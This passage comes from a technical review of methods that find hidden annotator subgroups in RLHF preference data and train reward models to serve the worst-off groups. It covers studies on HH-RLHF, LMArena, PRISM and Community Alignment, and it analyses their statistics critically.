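If μ is 1 for response a and 0 for response b, and σ is 0.5 for both, the model puts a's chance of winning at 92%. The loss is then 0.08 if a wins and 2.54 if it loses. Raising σ(a) to 2 lowers the chance to 69% and changes the losses to 0.38 and 1.16. The wider spread gives a lower average loss if a loses more than about 18% of these comparisons. Lowering μ(a) would also reduce the average loss on this one pair, so distinguishing a large σ from a low μ takes comparisons with many other responses. A response with a large σ loses to weak responses and beats strong ones more often than a response with the same μ and a smaller σ.

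The other version uses a fixed set of score levels and learns a probability for each. Unlike a normal distribution, the result can have two peaks, one for people who love a response and one for people who hate it.

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues define

r² = (variance of μ between responses) / (variance of μ between responses + average of σ²).

If the means have a variance of 4 and the average σ² is 1, r² is 0.8. The prompt and response then account for 80% of the variation in scores, and hidden context accounts for the other 20%. That 20% would remain even with unlimited comparisons, because it doesn't come from a lack of data.

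In the simulation described earlier, where people disagreed only about responses numbered 0.8 or higher, the method correctly gave those responses wide spreads. Siththaranjan and colleagues then tried it on HH-RLHF, training separate models on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data and the two combined.

| Training data | r², normal version | r², version with score levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
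| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two objectives lowered r² in both versions, although the models had no labels for the objective. This is good evidence that r² responds to a large conflict in the data. However, r² is harder to use on a dataset with unknown contents, because no fixed value signals a problem. The same value, 0.53, appears for the mixed data in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other. A developer who had only the mixed data would have nothing to compare it with.

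The test also used two large groups with sharply different instructions. If two groups' scores for a response differ by d and one group makes up a share p of the comparisons, the difference adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. For the same d, a group that makes up 5% of the comparisons therefore adds about a fifth as much variance as one that makes up 50%, so r² is least sensitive to the small subgroups that an average already hides. Careless clicking also lowers r², because the method treats it as hidden context.

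Another limitation is that the model draws the scores for different responses independently, so it doesn't record whether the people who dislike one response also dislike another. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, call the missing information "persistent annotator identity". Suppose half of the users value responses A and B at 1 and C at 0, and the other half value A and B at 0 and C at 1. All three responses have the same spread of scores, but a chatbot that gives A and then B pleases the same people twice, while one that gives B and then C pleases everyone once. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this doesn't matter when a system is judged on one response at a time, but it does matter to a user who asks a chatbot many questions.

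Developers can read the responses with the widest spreads to look for a cause. They can also rank responses cautiously, using a low point in each one's range, such as the score it would exceed 99% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this made the reward model less likely to favour harmful responses, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. But it doesn't help every minority. In the college-aid example, the cautious score for mentioning the Pell Grant is the majority's −1, so a response that leaves it out still ranks higher.

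### Sorting comparisons into types

Mixture methods assume that the data come from a fixed number of types, K, each with its own scores. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, model the chance that a beats b on prompt x as

P(a beats b) = Σ_k w_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b)).

Here r_k is the score that type k gives (σ is the logistic function again), and w_k(x) is the estimated share of type k among comparisons on that prompt. Training works as follows:

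1. Take an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters and freeze it.
2. Add K new output layers, or heads, each of which produces its own score.
3. Add a small network, the router, that reads the prompt and sets the weights w_k.
4. Train the heads and the router together to make the recorded choices probable, with an extra term that stops one head from taking all the weight.

Shen and colleagues justify this by proving that when subgroups differ, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that more data can't remove. For example, suppose two equally large subgroups pick A 90% and 10% of the time. With a single score difference, the best prediction is 50%, which gives an average loss of 0.69. A model given the annotator's subgroup would have a loss of 0.33. However, a mixture model without that information also predicts 50%, so its loss is still 0.69. On anonymous data, training therefore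 separates the subgroups only where several heads fit the pattern over many pairs better than one head can. That depends on the features in the frozen model and on how much the prompt reveals about the annotator.

To test whether the heads match known groups, Shen and colleagues used two datasets in which responses are judged on several attributes. HelpSteer2 has five attributes, including helpfulness and verbosity, and RPR has nine, including clarity and humour. The researchers turned the judgements on each attribute into comparisons, removed training pairs for which every attribute favoured the same response, and mixed the rest without attribute labels. The known groups in this test are therefore attributes rather than groups of people.

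For each attribute, MiCRo reports the accuracy of whichever head did best. The average was 92.1% on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65.9% and 76.3% for a single head. Picking the best of several heads by test accuracy inflates these averages, but another model with the same number of heads did clearly worse under the same rule. A mixture whose weights ignored the prompt came much closer to MiCRo, whose average was only 5.5% higher on RPR and 1.1% higher on HelpSteer2 in relative terms.

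The results for individual heads show more clearly what the method recovered. The table gives accuracy on six of the RPR attributes for the single head and three of MiCRo's ten heads.

| | Clarity | Scientific rigour | Factual accuracy | Creativity | Storytelling | Linguistic creativity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single head | 47% | 33% | 42% | 68% | 84% | 87% |
| Head 4 | 100% | 95% | 96% | 33% | 35% | 28% |
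| Head 8 | 28% | 21% | 31% | 90% | 88% | 95% |
| Head 9 | 92% | 89% | 87% | 46% | 51% | 65% |

The single head favoured creativity and did worse than chance on clarity, rigour and accuracy. MiCRo separated these two groups of attributes well, but its ten heads mostly fell into two groups as well. Six did well on the creative attributes and badly on clarity, and the other four did the reverse. MiCRo therefore recovered the main conflict in the data but did not separate the nine attributes from one another. Shen and colleagues suggest that the heads overlap because the attributes are correlated.

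A developer still needs to know which head suits which user. In a second stage, Shen and colleagues add a description of what the user wants to the prompt and retrain the router on 50 labelled examples per attribute. For each example, they multiply every head's weight by exp(−loss/τ), rescale the weights, and train the router to predict the results. Because τ was at most 0.001, almost all the weight goes to the head that predicted the example best. Accuracy on RPR was then 82.2%, though the single head didn't have the descriptions.

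The gain was much smaller when the heads were trained on preference-700K, a large pool of ordinary preference datasets that includes HH-RLHF. MiCRo reached 81.1% on RPR, compared with 80.0% for a single head. Most of the large improvement therefore seems to depend on training data built from conflicting attributes, which are easier to separate than the disagreements in a typical dataset.

### Sorting annotators into types

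If the data include annotator identifiers, a mixture can assign whole people to types instead of single comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues do this by combining DPO with expectation–maximization, a standard algorithm for fitting models with unobserved categories:

1. Make K copies of the language model and assume that all K types are equally common.
2. For each annotator, calculate how probable each copy makes all of that person's choices. Multiply by how common the type is, and rescale so that the annotator's K results add up to 1. These are the annotator's membership weights.
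3. Set each type's share of the population to its average membership weight.
4. Train each copy with DPO on everyone's comparisons, counting each comparison in proportion to the annotator's membership weight for that type.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, each with its own copy of the reward model. The first type's copy gives each of one annotator's choices a probability of 60%, and the second type's copy gives each of them 40%. After one comparison, the annotator's membership weights are 60% and 40%. After ten, the odds are (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, so the weight on the first type is about 98%. If the ten comparisons were anonymous, they couldn't be combined this way, and the weight for each would stay at 60%.

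If an annotator's type is related to the prompts they write, the algorithm may partly sort people by topic. If the model copies behave identically, the algorithm weights each annotator equally across them and can't separate types until something makes the copies differ. Different starting points can therefore lead to different groupings.

The evidence that this algorithm recovers known groups is weak so far. In the simulation described earlier, its models for two opposed types were far less accurate than models trained on the true types. But each simulated person made only one choice, which made the test hard, and the example above suggests that more choices per person should help.

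A robotics study had more encouraging results with this general approach. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated users who labelled short clips of a moving robot as good or bad. Because each user supplied only a few noisy labels, they first trained a network to represent the movements without labels. They then used expectation–maximization to sort users into K groups, each with its own reward model. To keep the reward models for small groups from overfitting, they also gave each user a small weight in the other groups. Their method grouped users more accurately than the alternatives they tested, but real annotators may not fall into clean types as the simulated users did by design.

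### Choosing the number of types

Both MiCRo and the algorithm from Chidambaram and colleagues treat K as a setting to tune. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on RPR was lower with one or five heads than with a larger number, but then levelled off. The extra heads were mostly redundant and got little weight, but the router needed more labelled examples when they were included. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data.

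A flat curve makes it fairly safe to choose a K that is too large, but it gives little information about how many subgroups exist. Kim and colleagues leave the choice to the company deploying the robots, which might pick a small K because it has to check each version for safety. That is a sensible way to decide how many models to maintain, but it doesn't show that there are K kinds of user.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues avoid setting K. They start with a random collection of candidate reward functions and put the comparisons in a random order. At each comparison, they discard the candidates that get it wrong, unless that would discard all the remaining ones. The survivor goes into the next collection, and they repeat this with new random orders until that collection is full. They then change the survivors slightly at random and start again. When two comparisons conflict, the earlier one determines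 which candidates survive, so different orders favour different candidates.

They prove that, if annotators never make mistakes, each group's best policy (the behaviour that suits it best) is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative does at least as well on every comparison and better on at least one. But many Pareto-optimal candidates match no group. If annotators are careless, a candidate might also survive because it fits a few random clicks. The method can produce a useful variety of reward models, and did so for language models in one test, but that variety isn't evidence of subgroups.

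### Two clusters of 21 workers

A small study of real annotators illustrates that a successful clustering can mean little. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used comparisons of Reddit post summaries, with an identifier for each paid worker. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model together with an embedding, a short list of numbers, for each of 21 workers. They then grouped the workers into two clusters by embedding and trained a separate reward model for each cluster.

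| Reward model | Test comparisons ranked as the worker did |
| --- | --- |
| One model for all 21 workers | 52.1% |
| Model for the first cluster | 53.2% |
| Model for the second cluster | 52.7% |

Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that personalised models fit each group better, but the gains are 1.1 and 0.6 percentage points, reported without error bars, and all three models perform close to chance. A model that can barely tell good summaries from bad ones has probably learned little about how individual workers differ.

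The comparison is also weak. The first figure is for all the workers and the others are for one cluster each, so a cluster could score higher simply because its comparisons are easier. A fairer test would run the shared model on each cluster's comparisons separately and include randomly chosen clusters as a control. There are more than a million ways to divide 21 people into two groups, and some will look meaningful by chance.

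The embeddings don't provide much support either. With embeddings of length 8, the most similar pair that Shashidhar and colleagues list has a cosine similarity of 0.80 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Among 21 embeddings pointing in random directions, about one of the 210 pairs would reach 0.80 on average. For 40 workers and length 16, the highest similarity they list is 0.68, and random embeddings would again produce about one such pair. The most similar pair also changed with the length of the embedding, from workers 8 and 9 at length 8 to workers 3 and 5 at length 16.

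The 21 workers may still have had different preferences. A better reward model might have found those differences, but this study is very weak evidence that it would.

### Readable differences between responses

After finding a cluster or a wide spread of scores, someone still has to work out what the disagreement is about. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a three-step method that starts from the content of the responses and produces descriptions in plain English.

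The method first converts both responses in a pair into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few features in a fixed list. The list has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active in a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of it and negative when the second does.

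Next, a language model reads five pairs of responses with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses in each pair, for example "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the second model's judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.

In the last step, they use the features to predict people's choices with the formula

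P(annotator picks the first response) = σ(α + β · feature + γ · difference in length).

A positive β means that people tend to choose the response with more of the feature, beyond any effect of length.

The first two steps don't use the annotators' choices, so they show what a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to discuss values, but the responses in PRISM varied mainly in style, tone and whether they answered the prompt, while those in Community Alignment varied more in content, such as whether they mentioned social justice. If two subgroups disagree about something that never varies within a pair, their choices can't reveal that disagreement.

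Averaged over datasets, the features captured about two thirds of the predictive signal that a trained reward model did. In an earlier version of the paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) report figures for individual datasets, ranging from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. The features therefore miss much of what drives choices in HH-RLHF.

The descriptions passed several checks. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for random inactive ones. Across five datasets, 43 of the method's top 50 features were significant predictors, compared with 28 of the top 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles that explain people's choices. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the LMArena users' dislike of refusals, the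 strongest preference in that dataset.

### Refusals on LMArena and in HH-RLHF

On LMArena, a response that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, with length held constant. In HH-RLHF, a response that complied with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing was 14 points less likely to win. Flippant jokes also had different effects across datasets, making a response more likely to win on LMArena and in a collection of Reddit comments but less likely to win in HH-RLHF.

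A developer who pools preference datasets such as HH-RLHF and LMArena without recording where each comparison came from creates hidden subgroups. These subgroups may differ because of how the labels were collected rather than what kinds of people gave them. HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels reflect the annotators' instructions as well as their values, whereas LMArena users could vote for whatever they liked.

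Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature. The refusals were mostly justified, and the winning responses often contained sexual, toxic or otherwise harmful material. A reward model trained on LMArena votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. A score this far below chance suggests that the model had learned to prefer unsafe responses.

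They then flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the largest values, so that the refusal counted as the winner, and retrained the reward model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its scores for other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error. The flipped pairs were a small part of the data, which came from two LMArena releases containing about 240,000 votes before filtering.

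This is the clearest practical success among the search methods covered here, because the search led to a specific set of comparisons and changing them had a measurable effect. However, the reward model still failed more than half of the safety test. It would also help to test whether the new model favours refusing harmless requests, since it learned from 1,000 more examples in which a refusal won.

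Flipping labels also overrides what the voters wanted. This is easy to defend when the request is to sexualise a child character, but harder when an adult asks for consensual erotic fiction.

### Preferences that divide annotators

Community Alignment includes annotator identifiers, so Movva and colleagues could also check whether its annotators disagree with each other. They let each annotator have their own β for a feature and assumed that these values follow a normal distribution. Their standard deviation measures how much annotators disagree about the feature.

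The most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Its average β was −0.37, meaning that most people preferred lists, but its standard deviation was 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

That figure comes from the fitted distribution, not from a count of people who like paragraphs. A normal distribution with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42 has about 19% of its area above zero. The fitted distribution would extend above zero whether annotators form two camps or vary smoothly. A histogram of individual annotators' values would help distinguish these cases if each person had made enough comparisons.

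Careless annotators can also make a feature look divisive. Someone who clicks at random has a β of zero for every feature, which increases the spread wherever attentive people have a strong preference. For example, direct and practical answers had an average β of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If 24% of annotators clicked at random and the rest all had a β of 0.51, the average and spread would be about the same, even though nobody disliked practical answers. The five most divisive features all had average effects of at least 0.25 in size, and the five least divisive had at most 0.07, which is what carelessness would tend to produce. But about 56% of annotators would have to click at random to explain the result for paragraphs, so that disagreement is probably real.

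In the earlier version of the paper, Movva and colleagues also divided the annotators into two random halves and ranked features by how divisive they were in each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few unusual people. They also used up to 16 of an annotator's conversations to estimate that person's preference about paragraphs, then used the estimate to predict the person's choices in other conversations. Predictions improved by only up to 1.1%, but the improvement was on new comparisons by the same people, so at least some of the difference between annotators persists.

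The same version reports that preferences about paragraphs vary with age, education and gender, and preferences about cultural or spiritual reflections vary with politics. The p-values are very small, but the tests treat all of a person's comparisons as independent, which exaggerates significance, as in the PRISM audit. The education result may also be related to Community Alignment's second recruitment wave.

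### What each method needs and misses

| Method | Data it needs | What it produces | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distributional preference learning | anonymous comparisons | a spread of scores for each response, and r² | who disagrees, and whether the cause is a subgroup or carelessness |
| MiCRo | anonymous comparisons, plus some examples with a description of what the user wants | K scores for each response | which people belong to which type |
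| Expectation–maximization with DPO | annotator identifiers and several choices per person | K language models and membership weights for each annotator | small groups, and groups that differ only on rare prompts |
| *What's In My Human Feedback?* | comparisons, plus annotator identifiers to find divisive features | named features and their effect on choices | errors of fact, and preferences that depend on the prompt |

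The last method has these gaps because Movva and colleagues removed questions with an objectively correct answer and embedded the responses without the prompts. Adding the prompts did not consistently improve their predictions, perhaps because a response often reveals what the user asked for. Even so, a feature's average effect can be close to zero if people like it on some prompts and dislike it on others.

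These methods can be combined. A developer with anonymous data could use distributional preference learning to find responses that divide people, and readable features to see what those responses have in common. If the developer also had annotator identifiers, they could then test whether the same people consistently take the same side.

### Telling a subgroup from an artefact

A mixture method produces K types from any data, including random clicks, so the existence of clusters isn't evidence of subgroups. For better evidence, the developer can assign each annotator to a type using half of their comparisons, then check whether the type's model predicts the other half better than a shared model does. To allow for chance, the developer should repeat the whole procedure with the annotator identifiers shuffled among the comparisons. Any gain that remains after shuffling comes from the method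 rather than from differences between annotators.

The method should also produce the same groups when rerun from a different random starting point. If two runs group people differently, as the embeddings of different lengths did for the 21 workers, the developer has no reason to trust either grouping.

A stable grouping that predicts new choices may still reflect differences in recruitment batches, instructions or prompts rather than values. The developer should therefore compare the groups with any records of recruitment, instructions and prompts, and ask members of each group to judge the same new pairs of responses, with some pairs shown twice.

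Reading the examples can show that a description of a preference is misleading. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. A beginner who asked for help building a website, for instance, got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. Annotators may therefore have rejected these responses for being off topic rather than out of indifference to the environment, especially since three quarters of them described themselves as politically centre or left. To test this explanation, a developer could write pairs in which sustainability is relevant and see whether annotators still reject the responses that emphasise it.

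A search that finds no subgroups is hard to interpret unless the developer knows which ones it could have found. To test this, the developer can pick 5% of annotators at random, reverse their choices between long and short responses, and run the search again. If the search misses this planted subgroup, it could also have missed a real one of the same size.

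## Trials of training for the worst-served group

Even when a developer knows which subgroups are in the preference data, ordinary training lets the largest ones determine most of what the reward model learns. Researchers have tried optimising for the group that fares worst, penalising differences between groups, reweighting difficult comparisons, and giving the reward model information about who is asking. Most of the trials used simulated groups or known group labels, so they show what a developer could do after finding the subgroups but not how to find them.

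### Maximising the lowest reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with a theorem about what a single reward model costs a group. They compare a language model trained on everyone's pooled preferences with one trained on the group's own. The gap is the difference between the two in the group's true reward, after subtracting the KL penalty. They prove that

gap ≥ C · ε(1 − s) / τ²,

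where s is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, τ is the strength of the KL penalty, and C depends on the reward model's features. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so the lower bound for a group with a 20% share is four times the bound for a group with 80%.

The paper calls this an impossibility result, which is true only in a limited sense, because the paper compares a single chatbot with a language model built for one group alone. If two groups want different responses to the same prompt, any single chatbot that can't tell them apart will fall short of that standard for at least one of them. This is also true of the chatbot that MaxMin-RLHF produces.

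The method works as follows:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each group. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable, refit the models and repeat.
2. Calculate the language model's current average reward for each group.
3. Update the language model towards the reward of the group with the lowest average.
4. Repeat from step 2.

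Step 2 has a weakness because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Suppose the language model averages 1.0 on group A's reward model and 1.5 on group B's, so training favours A. Adding 1 to every score from A's reward model would make B the worst-off group instead. Measuring each group's improvement over the starting model would remove the arbitrary constant.

In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. RLHF with one reward model produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because a single review can satisfy both groups.

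For a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play annotators with contrasting preferences. The training data came from 60 simulated users, split evenly between two groups. After four rounds, the method had sorted them all correctly. The researchers also varied the ratio of the two groups and measured the accuracy of a single reward model. The last column below is calculated from the other two, using the ratio in the training data.

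| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy on the majority | Accuracy on the minority | Average on a test set with the same ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

A developer who looked only at the average would see almost no difference between the top and bottom rows, but accuracy on the minority is 28 points lower in the bottom row.

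The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF fixes this is weaker. GPT-4 compared each trained language model with the original, Tulu2-7B, on 50 prompts. For the second group in each of three simulated populations, MaxMin-RLHF won 60.0%, 56.0% and 55.6% of comparisons, while a single reward model trained on the 10:1 ratio led to win rates of 45–46%. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from an even mix of users, and a single reward model trained on an even mix led to win rates of 52.0%, 54.0% and 52.6%. The gain over those rates is 2 to 8 points, and a win rate based on 50 prompts has a margin of error of about 14 points.

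### When the worst-off group is small

MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's preferences only from that group's comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, point out that this works badly for small groups. The error bound for a reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group that supplies 5% of the data has a bound about 4.5 times that of the full dataset. Training a language model on a poor estimate of a minority's preferences may not help the minority much. When the researchers repeated the film-review test, the minority had to make up about 20% of the population before MaxMin-RLHF served the two groups about equally well.

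Their alternative assumes that groups have some preferences in common. It writes the parameters of group g's reward model as

θ_g = B · w_g,

where B is a layer that all groups share and w_g is a short list of weights for group g. Everyone's comparisons help to fit B. For example, if both groups want correct answers but only one wants long explanations, the majority's data can teach the model to recognise correctness, and the minority's data mainly have to determine how much weight each quality gets.

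Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for each group that depends only on the size of the whole dataset. The bound can't be literally right for every group, because a group with no comparisons would have no data to determine its weights. But learning a few weights does take much less data than training a whole reward model.

They tested the method on film reviews and on school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and step-by-step explanation for the minority. The table shows each method's win rate, which is how often its responses scored higher on the minority's formula than those of a language model trained on the true scores. A win rate of 50% would mean the method matched that model.

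| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics: MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics: SharedRep-RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 20 points comes from the mathematics test with a 5% minority. MaxMin-RLHF did much worse there than with a 1% minority, even though it had more data from the group, so an unlucky training run may account for part of the gain. With minorities of 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did better. These results are reasonable evidence that sharing data between groups helps when a group supplies a tenth of the data or less, at least if the groups share some preferences.

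Identifying the worst-off group also takes data. In the paper's analysis, the number of comparisons sufficient to identify it grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly that group differs from the others. Halving Δ therefore multiplies that number by 16.

### Weighting groups by their loss

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to DPO. As with classifiers, training gives more weight to groups with a higher loss. The losses depend only on differences between responses, so the arbitrary zero that affects MaxMin-RLHF isn't a problem.

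Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name to each prompt. In the college-aid example, group DRO could only give the two responses equal scores, because the prompt didn't identify the group asking. With the group in the prompt, the language model can learn a different answer for each group. They prove that it then makes no difference whether the reward-maximising step also targets the worst group, because choosing the best response for one group no longer prevents the model from choosing the best response for another.

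The main trial fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan about subjects such as politics, religion and technology. A country's most popular answer counted as the preferred response, and a random other answer counted as the rejected one. Compared with IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss, group robust training improved accuracy on the worst-served country and reduced the differences in loss between countries.

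The two worst-served groups were numbers 2 and 5, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbers follow the paper's order of countries. Of the five countries, Japan had the most questions (712) and China had the fewest (309), so giving small groups more weight would have favoured the wrong countries. Group robust training also beat weighting by size in a simulation where groups differed in both size and difficulty.

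The trial hides disagreement within each country. If 40% of Nigerians choose one answer and every other answer is less popular, that answer becomes the Nigerian preference, and the other 60% become a hidden subgroup. A model could do equally well on all five countries and still fail most of the people in one of them.

Ramesh and colleagues warn that training for the worst-served group often worsens results on average or for the best-served group. They offer a setting that balances the worst-served group against the average, but do not settle how to choose it. They expect little benefit if the groups are similar in size and difficulty.

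### Penalising differences between groups

Another approach is to penalise a reward model for treating groups differently. Li and colleagues, who audited nine reward models on PRISM, also propose a remedy called Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It uses pairs of answers that a language model wrote as if it belonged to two different groups. Starting from an existing reward model, it minimises

(1 − λ) · average of (score of answer 1 − score of answer 2)² + λ · (change in the model's parameters)².

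The first term makes the scores of the paired answers more similar, and the second keeps the reward model close to its original version. The table gives the average disparity over nine demographic attributes and the model's average score across four categories of a general test (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning).

| Reward model | Disparity before | Disparity after | General score before | General score after |
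| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 5.9 points | 3.4 points | 65.4% | 60.8% |
| RM-LLaMA-3.2-3B | 5.5 points | 3.1 points | 90.9% | 82.3% |

Li and colleagues describe the loss as a slight compromise, but it nearly doubles the larger model's error rate, from 9.1% to 17.7%.

The lower disparity is also hard to interpret, because making a reward model worse can reduce disparity by itself. Suppose a model agrees with one group 68% of the time and with another 60%. If its advantage over guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, halves for both groups, the rates become 59% and 55%. The disparity falls from 8 points to 4, although the model now serves both groups worse. Li and colleagues report better agreement with some poorly served groups, so this can't be the whole explanation. But they picked the best value of λ using the test data, which makes the results look better than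 they would on new data.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, work with annotators' actual choices instead of imitated viewpoints. For each group g, they define

q(g) = the average probability that the reward model gives to the choices of annotators in group g.

This is a smooth version of the agreement rate, so a training algorithm can adjust it gradually. Training minimises the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss while keeping every group's q within a tolerance γ of a reference group's. If a group falls outside this tolerance, its penalty rises until the gap closes. With ten groups, comparing each one with the reference group takes 9 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 45, but two other groups can then differ by as much as 2γ.

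This is the "demographic parity" version of the method. The "equalized odds" version compares groups separately on pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. The "counterfactual fairness" version compares only people who share an attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from various social groups. For the ambiguous questions, the right answer is that there isn't enough information, but a biased model chooses an answer based on a stereotype. The table compares the original language models with the demographic parity version.

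| Model | Bias on ambiguous questions | Accuracy on ambiguous questions | Accuracy on clear questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 → 6.8 | 63.9% → 63.2% | 83.2% → 83.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 → 9.2 | 42.1% → 46.6% | 71.9% → 72.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 → 9.1 | 59.0% → 59.2% | 74.1% → 75.1% |

Across all three versions of the method, accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points. This isn't directly comparable with the much larger loss for FaRM, because the two trials measure different things. BBQ tests for stereotypes about the people in a question, while the training constraint concerns the people who judged the responses. The BBQ results therefore don't show how much treating annotators equally reduces agreement with them. The comparison also doesn't include a reward model trained on PRISM without the constraint, so training on PRISM might account for some of the improvement.

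The researchers did include an ordinary classifier as a baseline in a separate test, which used census data to predict whether people had a job. The constraint reduced the gap between groups from 3.7 points to 0.7, and accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 87.7% for the baseline. Whether someone has a job is a matter of fact, so the result is encouraging for cases where every group has the same correct answer, but it provides little evidence about groups that want different things.

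The method also has a mathematical guarantee, but one of its error terms shrinks only with the square root of the smallest group's size. PRISM has three Sikh participants, so the guarantee provides little assurance for them.

Equality constraints can also make a reward model worse for one group without helping anyone else. This can happen when the model predicts that group's choices better because the group is more consistent. Worst-group training avoids this problem because making the model worse for a better-served group does not improve the training objective.

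### Reweighting without group labels

A reward model can also fail because the mix of prompts changes. For instance, legal questions might make up 2% of the training data but 30% of what users ask. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) prepares for such changes without labelling the prompts. It looks for the reward model r that minimises

the highest Bradley–Terry loss over all data distributions within distance ρ of the training data.

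For each small batch of comparisons, the algorithm finds the weights within that distance that make the average loss highest, then takes a training step using them. The method makes a similar change to how the language model is trained.

If KL divergence measures the distance, each comparison's weight is proportional to exp(loss/c), where c depends on ρ. For example, if c is 1 and four comparisons have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.1, the last gets 67% of the weight instead of 25%. A larger ρ lowers c and concentrates the weight more.

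This could in principle protect a subgroup that nobody has identified, as long as its comparisons have high losses. But the loss doesn't show why a comparison is difficult. The one with a loss of 2.1 could be a legal question that the model handles badly, a choice by someone with unusual tastes, or a misclick. Fitting that comparison more closely is clearly a good idea only in the first case. It's also hard to know how large ρ should be without group labels.

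### What the trials knew about their groups

| Method | Groups in the trial | Information the method used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MaxMin-RLHF | users simulated by GPT-4 | annotator identifiers and the number of groups |
| SharedRep-RLHF | two scoring formulas | each annotator's group |
| Group robust preference optimization | survey answers from five countries | the country |
| FaRM | imitated group members in training | the group that each answer imitates |
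| Fairness Aware Reward Optimization | PRISM participants | participants' survey answers |

Of these methods, only MaxMin-RLHF had to find its groups. This was easy because there were only two, their instructions contrasted, and the number of groups was given in advance. If subgroups are hidden, a developer would first need one of the search methods from the previous section, and any mistakes in the search would affect the training. For example, if a search puts half of a minority into the majority's group, worst-group training will protect only the other half.

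### Careless and mistaken groups

The most serious objection to worst-group training is that a group may have a high loss because its members are careless or wrong, in which case training would amplify their errors.

Suppose two groups judge the same pair of responses, and the reward model has no information about who is judging. The majority picks the better response 80% of the time, while a small group clicks at random. A score difference of 1.39 matches the majority's 80% rate and gives the majority an average loss of 0.50, but it gives the random group a loss of 0.92. The lowest possible loss for the random group is 0.69, which requires a score difference of zero. Worst-group training therefore reduces the difference to zero, and the reward model no longer scores the better response higher. This happens whatever the size of the random group, so a dozen careless people with their own group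 label would be enough to cause it.

This could plausibly happen with real data. For instance, the less educated annotators in Community Alignment may have had different tastes or may have clicked carelessly. A developer who used education as the group label would give their comparisons the most weight before knowing which was true. The harm is smaller if the model is given the group label, because it can then predict a score difference of zero for one group without affecting the others.

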